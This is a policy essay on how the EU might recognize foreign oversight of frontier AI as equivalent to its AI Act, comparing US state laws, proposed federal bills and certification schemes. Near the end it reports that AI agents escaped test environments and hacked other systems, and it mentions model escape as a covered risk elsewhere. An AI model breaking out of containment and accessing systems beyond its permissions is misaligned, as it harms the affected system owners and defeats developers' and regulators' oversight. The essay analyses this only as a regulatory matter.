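Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 55* links this term to the most powerful capabilities and to potentially widespread harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

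The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that the model is less capable than presumed. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include test results, the number of users and access to tools.

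The provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties, and open-source developers have no exemption from them:

- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level".
- It must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
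- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

A provider can show that it complies by following a code of practice or by other adequate means. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

The words "at Union level" would matter if the EU ever considered accepting foreign oversight in place of its own. A risk assessment written for Canadian authorities might assess the risk of biological weapons just as well, since a model that helps to build one is as dangerous in Europe as in Canada. But it might not cover a risk that depends on European conditions, such as how hospitals in several member states use the same model.

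### What the Act says about foreign bodies

Article 39 is one of two provisions that at first seem to allow foreign oversight. It covers "notified bodies", the independent organisations that check whether certain high-risk products meet the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, an organisation from a country that has an agreement with the EU may do this work if it meets the requirements for European notified bodies or ensures "an equivalent level of compliance". The law firm Mishcon's annotated copy, *Article 39*, links the provision to the EU's World Trade Organization (WTO) commitments on mutual recognition of test results.

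With such an agreement, a laboratory in Japan could test the AI in a medical scanner against European requirements before the manufacturer sold the scanner in France, as Japanese laboratories already do for radio equipment. The word "equivalent" describes the laboratory, not Japan's AI law. Article 39 is in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, which doesn't require a certificate from a notified body. The main requirements for the scanner apply only from August 2028, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

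Article 2(4) is worded more like data protection law. It exempts foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI in police and judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided that they offer "adequate safeguards" for fundamental rights. Without this exemption, the Act would apply to the Canadian police if they ran a suspect's photograph through a face-matching system and sent the result to the Spanish police, because the Spanish police would use the output in the EU.

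Under Recital 22, the bodies that supervise police and judicial authorities under the Act assess whether the cooperation agreement contains adequate safeguards, and the Commission makes no finding about Canada. The exemption covers the Canadian police as users of AI but not the company that developed the system. It also concerns rights in criminal cases, so the Commission could learn very little from it about whether Canada can prevent a frontier model from causing a disaster.

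In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus added an equivalence clause to the Act, but one that recognizes only the EU's own laws. For AI in products such as medical devices, the Commission can limit particular duties under the Act where European product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. It must specify the systems and duties by August 2027, and the overall level of protection must not fall. Comparing individual duties would suit frontier AI better than a single decision about a whole country, but the clause doesn't cover general-purpose models.

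### A prediction from 2022

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung examined whether the draft Act would change AI products and laws outside Europe, as the GDPR had done for privacy. It could do so partly through "conditionality", in which the EU gives countries with similar rules easier access to its market. They cited adequacy decisions as one example and noted that EU financial regulation often contains conditionality clauses.

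They thought conditionality was unlikely for AI because it requires either equivalence clauses or a law that applies far beyond the EU's borders, and they expected neither. The draft Act had no provisions on adequacy assessments. They expected it to apply only to companies that put products on the EU market, and thought the EU could probably protect its consumers without going further.

They were right about equivalence clauses in EU law. The draft they read did not yet contain the duties for models with systemic risk, but their prediction held through that major expansion of the Act and the amendments of 2026. They understated the Act's geographical reach, which extends to foreign systems whose output is used in Europe. Their forecast was about the EU, and legislators elsewhere have been more willing to write equivalence clauses, as some American states now do for frontier AI.

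Without such clauses, the EU has one less incentive to offer governments that might match its rules. Japan wrote special rules for European data to obtain an adequacy decision, and Israel added new duties to keep one. A government that passes a strict frontier AI law does not gain easier access to the European market for its developers. Siegmann and Anderljung expected other countries to copy parts of the Act anyway, mainly because it would be an early and detailed model for their own laws. That may well happen, but the Commission has no duty to check whether a government enforces the rules it has copied, whereas it must check enforcement before adopting an adequacy decision.

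### An organisation that certifies countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a much stronger form of conditionality. Its twelve authors, two of whom worked for Microsoft, suggested that governments create an International AI Organization to certify countries, not companies or individual models. It would cover only civilian AI, which excludes systems that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. This was because companies were doing most frontier development, and the authors thought military arms control would take longer to agree.

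The organisation would develop minimum standards together with companies and national regulators. Each country could choose its own legal method of meeting them. The authors sketch one version, in which every certified country would have to issue three kinds of licence:

| Licence for | Example of a threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A model | 10^24 operations in training, a tenth of the EU's figure | The developer describes the data, training method and hardware in advance; the developer or outside testers evaluate the risks; the regulator controls access after release |
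| A developer | An amount of computation still to be set | The developer shows that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules before |
| A data centre | 1,000 specialised chips | The operator accounts for its chips, refuses unlicensed developers and projects, and reports customers who train frontier models |

Auditors would then examine whether a country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. This part of the proposal follows the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental anti-money-laundering body that judges countries on eleven practical outcomes as well as on their legislation. A small country without technical staff could ask the proposed organisation to monitor its companies directly, but would still have to punish violations itself.

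Participating governments would punish uncertified countries through trade, since the organisation itself would have no power to do so. They would ban AI products if any country in the supply chain lacked certification. The ban could extend to ordinary goods, so a carmaker that used an AI model from an uncertified country to design a car might be unable to sell that car in any participating state. Governments could also stop exporting advanced chips to uncertified countries.

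In the strictest version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law before it could be certified. Governments often hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would prefer the others to bear the cost. If the bans were already law in every certified country, governments would have to act to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch and might unravel if one of the largest markets left.

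### Precedents in aviation, shipping and finance

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises aviation and publishes the results. It cannot ground an airline, but national authorities act on its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China recognizes foreign crew licences only if the requirements for them meet ICAO's minimum.

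Similarly, the International Maritime Organization audits its member states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that fails to comply. The FATF puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

The paper cites aviation safety as evidence that such systems succeed. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must account for much of the decline. The paper also reports that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but acknowledges that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. The FATF figures suggest that governments will change their rules when access to foreign markets or finance is at stake, but they are much weaker evidence that the new rules reduce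 harm.

### Certification and adequacy compared

| | Adequacy decision | Proposed certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission, under EU law | An international organisation, under common standards |
| What the assessment covers | A country's data protection, including its intelligence agencies' access to data | A country's rules for civilian AI and its capacity to enforce them |
| What refusal costs | Companies must arrange contracts or other safeguards | Participating states ban the country's AI products and may stop selling it chips |

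Common standards would remove much of the unfairness that American critics saw in the Schrems judgments, because European governments would have to pass the same audit as everyone else. The assessment would also exclude intelligence agencies, so the organisation would largely avoid the issue on which the Court struck down both American adequacy decisions.

The greatest difference is what happens when a country is refused. Australia never received an adequacy decision, but European companies can still send data there under contracts. The proposal has no similar fallback for a developer whose country fails. That gives governments a strong reason to comply, but it also makes it harder to refuse them. In 2013 the Commission hesitated to revoke Safe Harbor, even though companies could have switched to contracts. An organisation that withdrew certification from the United States or China would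 cut its other members off from many of the best models, so it would probably try hard to find a reason to keep the certification in place.

The FAA's programme combines features of both systems. The FAA alone decides, as the Commission does for data, but it measures foreign governments against an international standard instead of US law. The EU could do the same for frontier AI if governments first agreed on a standard. A national decision can also be quick. In 2015 the United Kingdom stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner from there crashed in the Sinai. Suspending flights to one airport is much easier than excluding a whole country's AI industry.

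### Objections to certification

International auditors might learn how the leading companies build their models and pass the secrets to rivals. Trager and his co-authors would therefore leave inspections of those companies to their home regulators, which would act as a "firewall". The organisation would still need some sensitive information to set standards. For example, a sensible computation threshold depends on how efficient the newest training methods are, and a company that had made training ten times more efficient would want to keep that secret. They suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which limits secret intelligence to a few staff bound by confidentiality agreements. They expect this to help but not to solve the problem fully.

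The firewall also limits the audit. The organisation would have to rely on the American regulator's account of American developers, whose models may well carry the greatest risks. It could examine the regulator's powers, budget and staff, but would struggle to find out whether a particular safety test had been done properly.

Rivalry between the major powers is another obstacle. They agreed on nuclear inspections and aviation safety partly because their interests coincided, and the paper accepts that their interests coincide less on AI. It suggests reserving seats on the board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, or starting with a small group of allies and admitting others later. A small group could move faster and share more information, but the countries left out would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate. The paper proposes that governments agree on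 the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Britain held the first AI safety summit in November 2023, but governments did not reach an agreement in the six months that followed.

Import bans might also violate trade law, but the authors argue that WTO treaties allow restrictions that are necessary for safety or that protect essential security interests, and that international standards would make the bans easier to defend. A ban might still have to pass a "necessity test" based on how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. The authors think effective bans would probably pass.

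It is doubtful that they would work, because a model is much harder to stop at a border than a car. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a company could download an openly released model from an uncertified country and use it to design a product. Customs officers would see no sign of this in the product. The paper acknowledges that software is difficult to control, but says only that export controls would have to evolve. Its proposed limits on chips are more practical, since chips are physical goods and few companies can make the most advanced ones.

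## 2025 and 2026: frontier AI laws begin to recognize equivalent rules

Since 2025, several governments have adopted similar rules for the same few developers, though they have not set up an organisation to certify countries. California, New York and Illinois have also written equivalence clauses into their frontier AI laws. These clauses let a developer meet certain state duties by following a US federal rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. They do not apply to foreign rules.

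### The rules that a finding would compare

The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk are broadly worded, and the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models supplies the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign commit to its measures. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, this chapter requires outside evaluators to test a model unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified experts. Companies complained that even this went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

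California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a much stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write rules and enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

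The state laws share much of their wording. A "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists ten things the framework must describe, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using a model internally. Smaller developers of frontier models don't need a framework, but they must report critical safety incidents.

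| Rules | Models covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Trained with at least 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | 15 days | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | 72 hours | Optional |
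| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | 72 hours | Annual audit from 2028 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CSIS lists Illinois's ordinary deadline as 15 days, but the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets it at 72 hours.

The most important difference between the states is that only Illinois requires an audit. New York's first version of RAISE required one, and California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025, but both states dropped it before the final text. The Illinois auditor can see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on safety frameworks. The auditor can therefore check whether a developer kept its promises,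 whereas Connolly's audit of the Safe Harbor list could only establish what companies had promised. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can redact parts of the report before the state sees it.

### Nine frameworks compared

CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six were American state bills: the three that became law, the vetoed California bill, and bills pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU Code, the voluntary commitments that leading companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, and a legislative proposal by the developer Anthropic. All nine included four duties for developers: to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version of it, assess the risks of their models, and take measures to reduce those risks.

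The laws agree less on which models and dangers these duties cover. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10^25 operations of training computation, a tenth of the American states' threshold. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training computation, counted three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The count is probably low because it includes only models whose computation outsiders can estimate, but it gives a rough idea of how many models the difference could affect.

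Every American bill covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most add the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. The EU Code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A developer whose model could sway an election would have to consider that risk under the Code, but not under the state laws.

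The thresholds for harm differ even more. Illinois defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Under EU law, a single death or serious damage to the environment can be a "serious incident". CSIS concludes that EU law covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

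CSIS attributes the shared duties to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped write several of the texts between 2023 and 2025. Bengio, for example, supported California's vetoed bill before he worked on the EU Code. CSIS doubts that the duties spread from Brussels, the route Siegmann and Anderljung had expected in 2022. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden.

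This common origin makes the laws' texts easier to compare, but it is only weak evidence that developers behave the same way under each law. Companies had already adopted the most widely accepted duties voluntarily, and that had not worked very well. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. The new laws may improve on voluntary adoption, but an assessor would need to see how each state enforces its law.

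### How the state clauses work

Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents to the US Department of Commerce within ten days. A developer in San Francisco would want to file that report and skip California's. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, would allow this in four steps:

1. **Designation.** California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that names the federal rule. The rule's standards for incident reporting must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require any report to California.
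2. **Declaration.** The developer tells the office that it intends to comply by following the federal rule.
3. **Substitution.** California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting duties to the extent that it follows the federal rule. If the developer misses the ten-day deadline, it breaks California law too.
4. **Withdrawal.** The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the test. The developer can also withdraw its declaration and return to the state's rule.

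A ten-day federal deadline would satisfy California, which allows fifteen days, but probably not New York, which allows 72 hours. The New York clause uses the same test, and the word "substantially" gives state officials some discretion, but a deadline more than three times as long is hard to call equivalent. A federal rule could therefore replace California's duty while leaving New York's in force.

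New York also requires a developer that relies on the federal rule to send the state copies of its incident reports at the same time as it sends them to the federal authorities, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). California's clause has no such requirement, so its officials could learn of a serious incident only if the federal agency passed the report on.

Illinois has the broadest clause, but it is also the hardest to use. The California and New York clauses cover only incident reporting, while under the Illinois clause a developer that follows a designated federal rule can also satisfy its duties on safety frameworks and audits. To be designated, the federal rule has to match Illinois law on incident reporting, the treatment of catastrophic risk and independent audits. The hypothetical ten-day rule requires no audit, so it could not replace even the Illinois reporting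 duty. The Illinois agency "shall" designate rules that qualify, whereas officials in California and New York may decline to.

Under the state clauses, whether a federal rule qualifies depends only on its content and purpose, while an adequacy assessment also considers whether the other government enforces its rules in practice. The state can still punish a developer that breaks the federal rule, so California needs less confidence in the federal regulator than the Commission needs in Japan's. But a state can only punish a breach it finds out about, which is why New York's requirement for copies matters.

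The clauses also let a state designate federal guidance, which may not be binding. If a developer declares that it will follow the guidance and then fails to, it violates state law. Safe Harbor similarly made voluntary promises enforceable, but a state would have firmer legal grounds than the FTC had, because the state's statute explicitly makes the failure a violation.

Unlike the GDPR, none of the three clauses sets a deadline for reviews, so a state agency might not notice that a federal rule had weakened until a developer or critic pointed it out.

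The legislators had domestic reasons for including these clauses. A federal law can displace a conflicting state law even without saying so, and a developer facing two sets of duties could argue that Congress had done this. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* that the clauses make a court less likely to agree, because a state that accepts equivalent federal rules removes much of the conflict. The legislators were thus trying to keep their laws in force as well as to reduce paperwork.

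No state appears to have designated a federal rule by December 2026. Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future step in September, and New York's clause doesn't take effect until January. States also have little to designate, because Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to report incidents. The clauses are evidence of what legislators will accept in principle, but not of how an agency decides that two rules are substantially equivalent.

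### Federal orders and bills

The Trump administration has mostly tried to stop states from regulating AI. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. The administration became more concerned about safety in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Officials briefly considered requiring a government review before release.

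According to CSIS, the executive order that followed in June made the review voluntary. Participating companies give the government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, also has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Neither arrangement could easily qualify under the state clauses, because giving officials early access to a model is different from reporting an incident.

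In practice, companies may not feel free to refuse. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes this as formalizing government approval for frontier models. It slightly overstates an arrangement based on requests, but it identifies a real difficulty for any foreign authority assessing American oversight. Officials may have examined GPT-5.6 thoroughly, but no statute requires them to examine the next model or sets the standard it must meet.

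On 12 June the government also issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. CSIS does not give the directive's legal basis or intended duration. The ban seems not to have remained absolute, because Britain's AI Security Institute reported in October that it was testing Mythos 5 in July. The directive's present status is unclear. Such a directive would complicate an equivalence finding, because the country that supervises a model could prevent the authority relying on that supervision from examining the model.

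Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which is law. The most detailed public text is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee the same day. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules and receive incident reports.

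The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), suggests how a real federal law might fare under the state tests. Its definition of a critical incident is broader than Illinois's. It would cover a thief copying a model even if nobody was hurt, while Illinois counts such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The bill would also require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit, in wording close to the Illinois act's. On these points, the July bill looks at least as strict as the strictest state law. Trahan has since revised it, and the AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, which could make that version harder for Illinois to designate.

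The July bill would also have licensed private "independent verification organisations" to assess the very largest developers. The Under Secretary would have had to revoke a licence on certain findings, such as that new technology had made an organisation's methods obsolete, or that models it had verified were not safe enough. An exception applied if the organisation had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The GDPR has no comparable list for adequacy decisions, and the Commission was able to spend months assessing what the end of the FTC's independence meant. A list like this would make it harder to leave such a question open, though some discretion would remain because somebody would still have to make the finding.

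The other two proposals are stricter. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer notes that all three proposals would let the government block dangerous models and that none would override stronger state laws. If one passed, developers would have both federal and state duties, and the equivalence clauses would have their first real use.

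### The search for a foreign clause

None of the three state clauses mentions a foreign government's law. The nearest reference is in the safety framework duties, which require a developer to describe how it incorporates "international standards". The FRONTIER Act has similar framework duties, and its definitions and rule-making provisions don't recognize foreign regimes either. A developer could cite the EU Code in its framework but would still have to meet every duty in the American text.

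A separate Illinois bill from February 2026, SB 3444 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*), went further. It would have protected developers from liability for disasters they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would normally have to publish a safety protocol, follow it and publish a report on each model. A developer with a broadly similar protocol could instead agree "to be bound by" the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The bill also treated compliance with another state's similar rules as compliance with its own.

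SB 3444 shows that an American legislator was willing to put European rules into an equivalence clause, but it is a poor model for one. No agency would have compared the two sets of rules or checked whether the Commission enforced its own. The legislature would have accepted the European requirements in advance, including any later changes to them. The bill would also have protected developers for merely agreeing to the European requirements, and the clause did not say that they would lose that protection if they broke them. SB 315, which Illinois enacted without a European clause, avoids this problem by making a breach of the federal rule a breach of state law.

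Other countries offer no clearer precedent. Japan's AI law of 2025 imposes few binding duties, so Japan has little to excuse foreign developers from. South Korea's AI framework act, in force since January 2026, regulates very large models and, much as the EU does, requires larger foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Britain has relied mainly on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with the developers' cooperation. None of the three is known to have a procedure for accepting another country's supervision of frontier AI in place of its own.

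California's confidentiality rules could make it harder for a foreign government to rely on the state. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign authorities. The Illinois bill has a similar list. New York's law is broader and allows transmission to "other governmental entities". A European authority that accepted Californian reports would probably have to get copies from the developer, as New York does under its own clause.

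### Brussels enforces its own rules

The EU has so far enforced the AI Act directly against foreign developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

The first major cases may involve American companies. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

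The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover this conduct, because the Act exempts research and testing and the agents were being tested when they escaped. This reading follows the text closely if the model was unreleased. It also fits the exemption's purpose, which is to let companies experiment without first meeting the rules for a finished product.

The Commission has two possible replies. The stronger is that the exemption covers only the period before release. If a model was already on sale in Europe, its provider had a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks, and a later test would not obviously suspend that duty. Whether this reply works depends on which models were involved. The weaker reply is that Article 2 excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, and an agent that breaks into another company's server is acting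 in the real world. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

In the United States, New York and Illinois require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and California has a confidential channel for such summaries. These duties can cover unreleased models, which the AI Act may not cover. Yet the state laws might not require a report of the escape itself. In the Illinois bill, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and hacking a server usually causes neither. The EU Code calls for developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, if the Act applies to the test.

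## Protecting rights and reducing risks: two meanings of equivalence

If the Commission ever compared American oversight of frontier AI with its own, it would first have to decide what must be equivalent. Under data protection law, it compares the rights people have in each system. The AI Act focuses mainly on how much harm AI is likely to cause, which suggests comparing the risk that remains under each regime. A foreign country could meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

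### The rights-based model

Essential equivalence rests on three articles of the Charter of Fundamental Rights: Article 7 on private life, Article 8 on personal data and Article 47 on effective remedies. Because these rights belong to individuals, they limit what the Commission can do.

Lynskey and colleagues explain that the Commission's discretion over adequacy is reduced because fundamental rights are at stake. The Commission can choose which countries to assess, but it cannot approve one on the ground that trade benefits outweigh a gap in protection.

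Anyone whose data is transferred abroad can start a challenge to an adequacy decision, as Schrems did, without showing that a foreign agency has read the data. Strong protections in one area cannot make up for a missing remedy in another.

### The risk-based model

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Both are matters of degree, so a regulator can accept a little more of one risk in return for much less of another. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, points to provisions that tolerate some remaining risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must mitigate the risks but need not eliminate them, which might be impossible. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce risks until what is left is "judged to be acceptable".

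The Act has no test for foreign regimes, but its definition of risk suggests one. An authority would ask whether people face no more risk under the foreign regime than under the domestic one. A missing duty would count against the foreign regime only to the extent that it made harm more likely or more severe, and a stricter duty elsewhere in that regime could compensate for it.

### A hypothetical comparison

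Suppose country A's authority tests every frontier model before release but gives people no way to complain about harm. Country B does not test models but has an independent body that hears complaints and can order a developer to fix a model or pay compensation. Country B is deciding whether to recognize A's regime as equivalent. The two regimes supervise similar developers with the same number of users. In this invented example, a major accident would injure 10,000 people and a smaller incident would injure five.

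| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major accident each year | 0.2 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Expected injuries from major accidents | 20 | 50 |
| Smaller incidents each year | 3 | 2 |
| Injuries from smaller incidents | 15 | 10 |
| **Total expected injuries each year** | **35** | **60** |
| Independent complaint body | No | Yes |

The expected injuries from major accidents are the yearly chance of an accident multiplied by 10,000. Regime A has more small incidents because nobody investigates complaints, but its testing prevents enough major accidents to outweigh them. On the risk-based test, B should recognize A, since A's total of 35 expected injuries is lower than B's 60. On the rights-based test, B should refuse, because a person injured under regime A has no remedy, even though the total is lower.

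The risk-based verdict depends heavily on the first row. If the true yearly chance of a major accident under regime A were above 0.45 per cent, A would be the more dangerous regime. Ten years without a major accident would be almost no evidence that the chance is 0.2 per cent rather than 0.45 per cent, because that would happen about 98 per cent of the time at the lower figure and about 96 per cent of the time at the higher one. B's authority would therefore have to trust the estimates of A's testers or test the models itself, whereas it could easily find out whether A has a complaint body.

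### Rights in the AI Act and risk in the GDPR

The two laws are more alike than the example suggests. The AI Act's first recital lists fundamental rights alongside health and safety as things to protect, and the Act bans some uses of AI outright. The GDPR requires companies to match their security measures to the risk. The authorities' 1998 guidance on adequacy already allowed the list of required principles to be longer or shorter depending on the risk of the transfer.

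The laws still differ in how risk affects legal duties and rights. Under the GDPR, a low risk may reduce the precautions a hospital has to take, but its patients keep their right to complain. Under the AI Act, the estimated risk largely determines whether a developer has a duty at all. If a model falls below the threshold for systemic risk and the Commission has not designated it, the Act does not require adversarial testing, even though the model might still hurt someone.

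Even together, the two laws may leave gaps in redress for people harmed by AI, as Yazgan (2026) argues in a student thesis, *The GDPR and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act*. If so, the Commission could not fairly refuse a foreign AI regime for lacking a remedy that Europeans don't have at home. Refusing it on that ground would repeat the double standard that American critics saw in the Schrems judgments.

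Defenders of the rights-based view can reply that a measure of total harm doesn't show who suffers it. A country might keep total harm low by testing models thoroughly in its main language and hardly at all in minority languages. Complaints would reveal such a failure, so giving people a remedy also helps a regulator find risks that its tests missed.

The risk-based view is most persuasive for disasters. A remedy is no use to people who have died, and few developers could compensate a million victims. Frontier AI laws are largely meant to prevent such events by requiring testing, security and incident reports, so comparing risks is the better starting point for these duties. But that comparison requires evidence about rare accidents, and no authority has that evidence yet.

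### Lifting a limit on exports, easing a condition on imports

An adequacy decision lifts a limit on exporting personal data, whereas an AI equivalence finding would ease a condition that foreign developers must meet to sell their models.

Without an adequacy decision, data exporters can still use contracts, but if B refuses to recognize A's AI regime, A's developers have to obey both sets of rules when they sell in B. In the hypothetical case, a model that had passed A's tests and was also subject to B's complaint body might be expected to cause about 30 injuries a year, 20 from major accidents and 10 from smaller incidents. Recognizing A in full would remove the complaint body and raise the total to 35.

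B's authority should therefore ask both whether A is safer than B and whether sparing developers the second set of duties is worth five more injuries a year. It could probably avoid this choice by keeping the complaint body and excusing A's developers from a less useful duty, such as filing the same incident report twice.

Trade law might also apply. Saluste argues that adequacy decisions count as "recognition" under the WTO's agreement on services, which forbids members from using recognition to discriminate and requires them to let other countries negotiate comparable arrangements. The EU has never notified the WTO of an adequacy decision. An AI equivalence finding would fit the definition of recognition at least as well when a developer sells access to its model as a service, because the finding would change the terms on which a foreign company may supply that service. If B recognized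 A, it would then have to give other countries a chance to negotiate comparable recognition.

### Who suffers the harm, and where

The hotel in Seville knows whose booking it sent to Chicago, so the law can give that guest rights over the record. If a frontier model helped an attacker sabotage a power grid, the victims might never have used the model or heard of its developer, and nobody could have named them beforehand. AI can also harm identifiable people, for example when a system wrongly rejects a job applicant, but the AI Act covers most such cases in its rules on high-risk systems, not its rules on frontier models.

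A frontier model can also do harm without entering B's market, if someone steals it from a laboratory in A or an agent escapes during a test. Refusing to recognize A's regime would not prevent this, because refusal only means that models sold in B must still meet B's own conditions. Data protection is different, because a hospital can usually protect its records from a foreign government by not sending them to that country.

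B therefore has good reason to examine how A oversees unreleased models, even if B itself imposes no duties on such models that it could waive. The prospect of recognition could give B some influence. For instance, B might accept A's incident reports only if A also warned B about model thefts and escapes.

### Equivalence in financial regulation

The EU has long experience of risk-based equivalence in finance, where the Commission calls the process "primarily a risk management exercise". By July 2019 the Commission had adopted more than 280 equivalence decisions for over 30 countries, according to its *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019). These decisions are a closer precedent for AI than adequacy decisions, because they let European authorities rely on a foreign firm's compliance with its own country's rules.

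A foreign regime must fully achieve the same outcomes as the European one but need not be identical to it. The Commission may expect stronger assurances from a country whose firms matter more to European markets. It can limit a finding of equivalence to certain firms, attach conditions or set an expiry date. Under reforms agreed in 2019, the European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities monitor approved countries and report on them confidentially every year, whereas the GDPR requires a review only every four years.

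The Commission has also withdrawn findings. After the EU tightened its law on credit rating agencies in 2013, some countries no longer met the standard. Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore decided that too little business was involved to justify changing their laws, and in July 2019 the Commission repealed its findings for all five. It renewed those for Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States.

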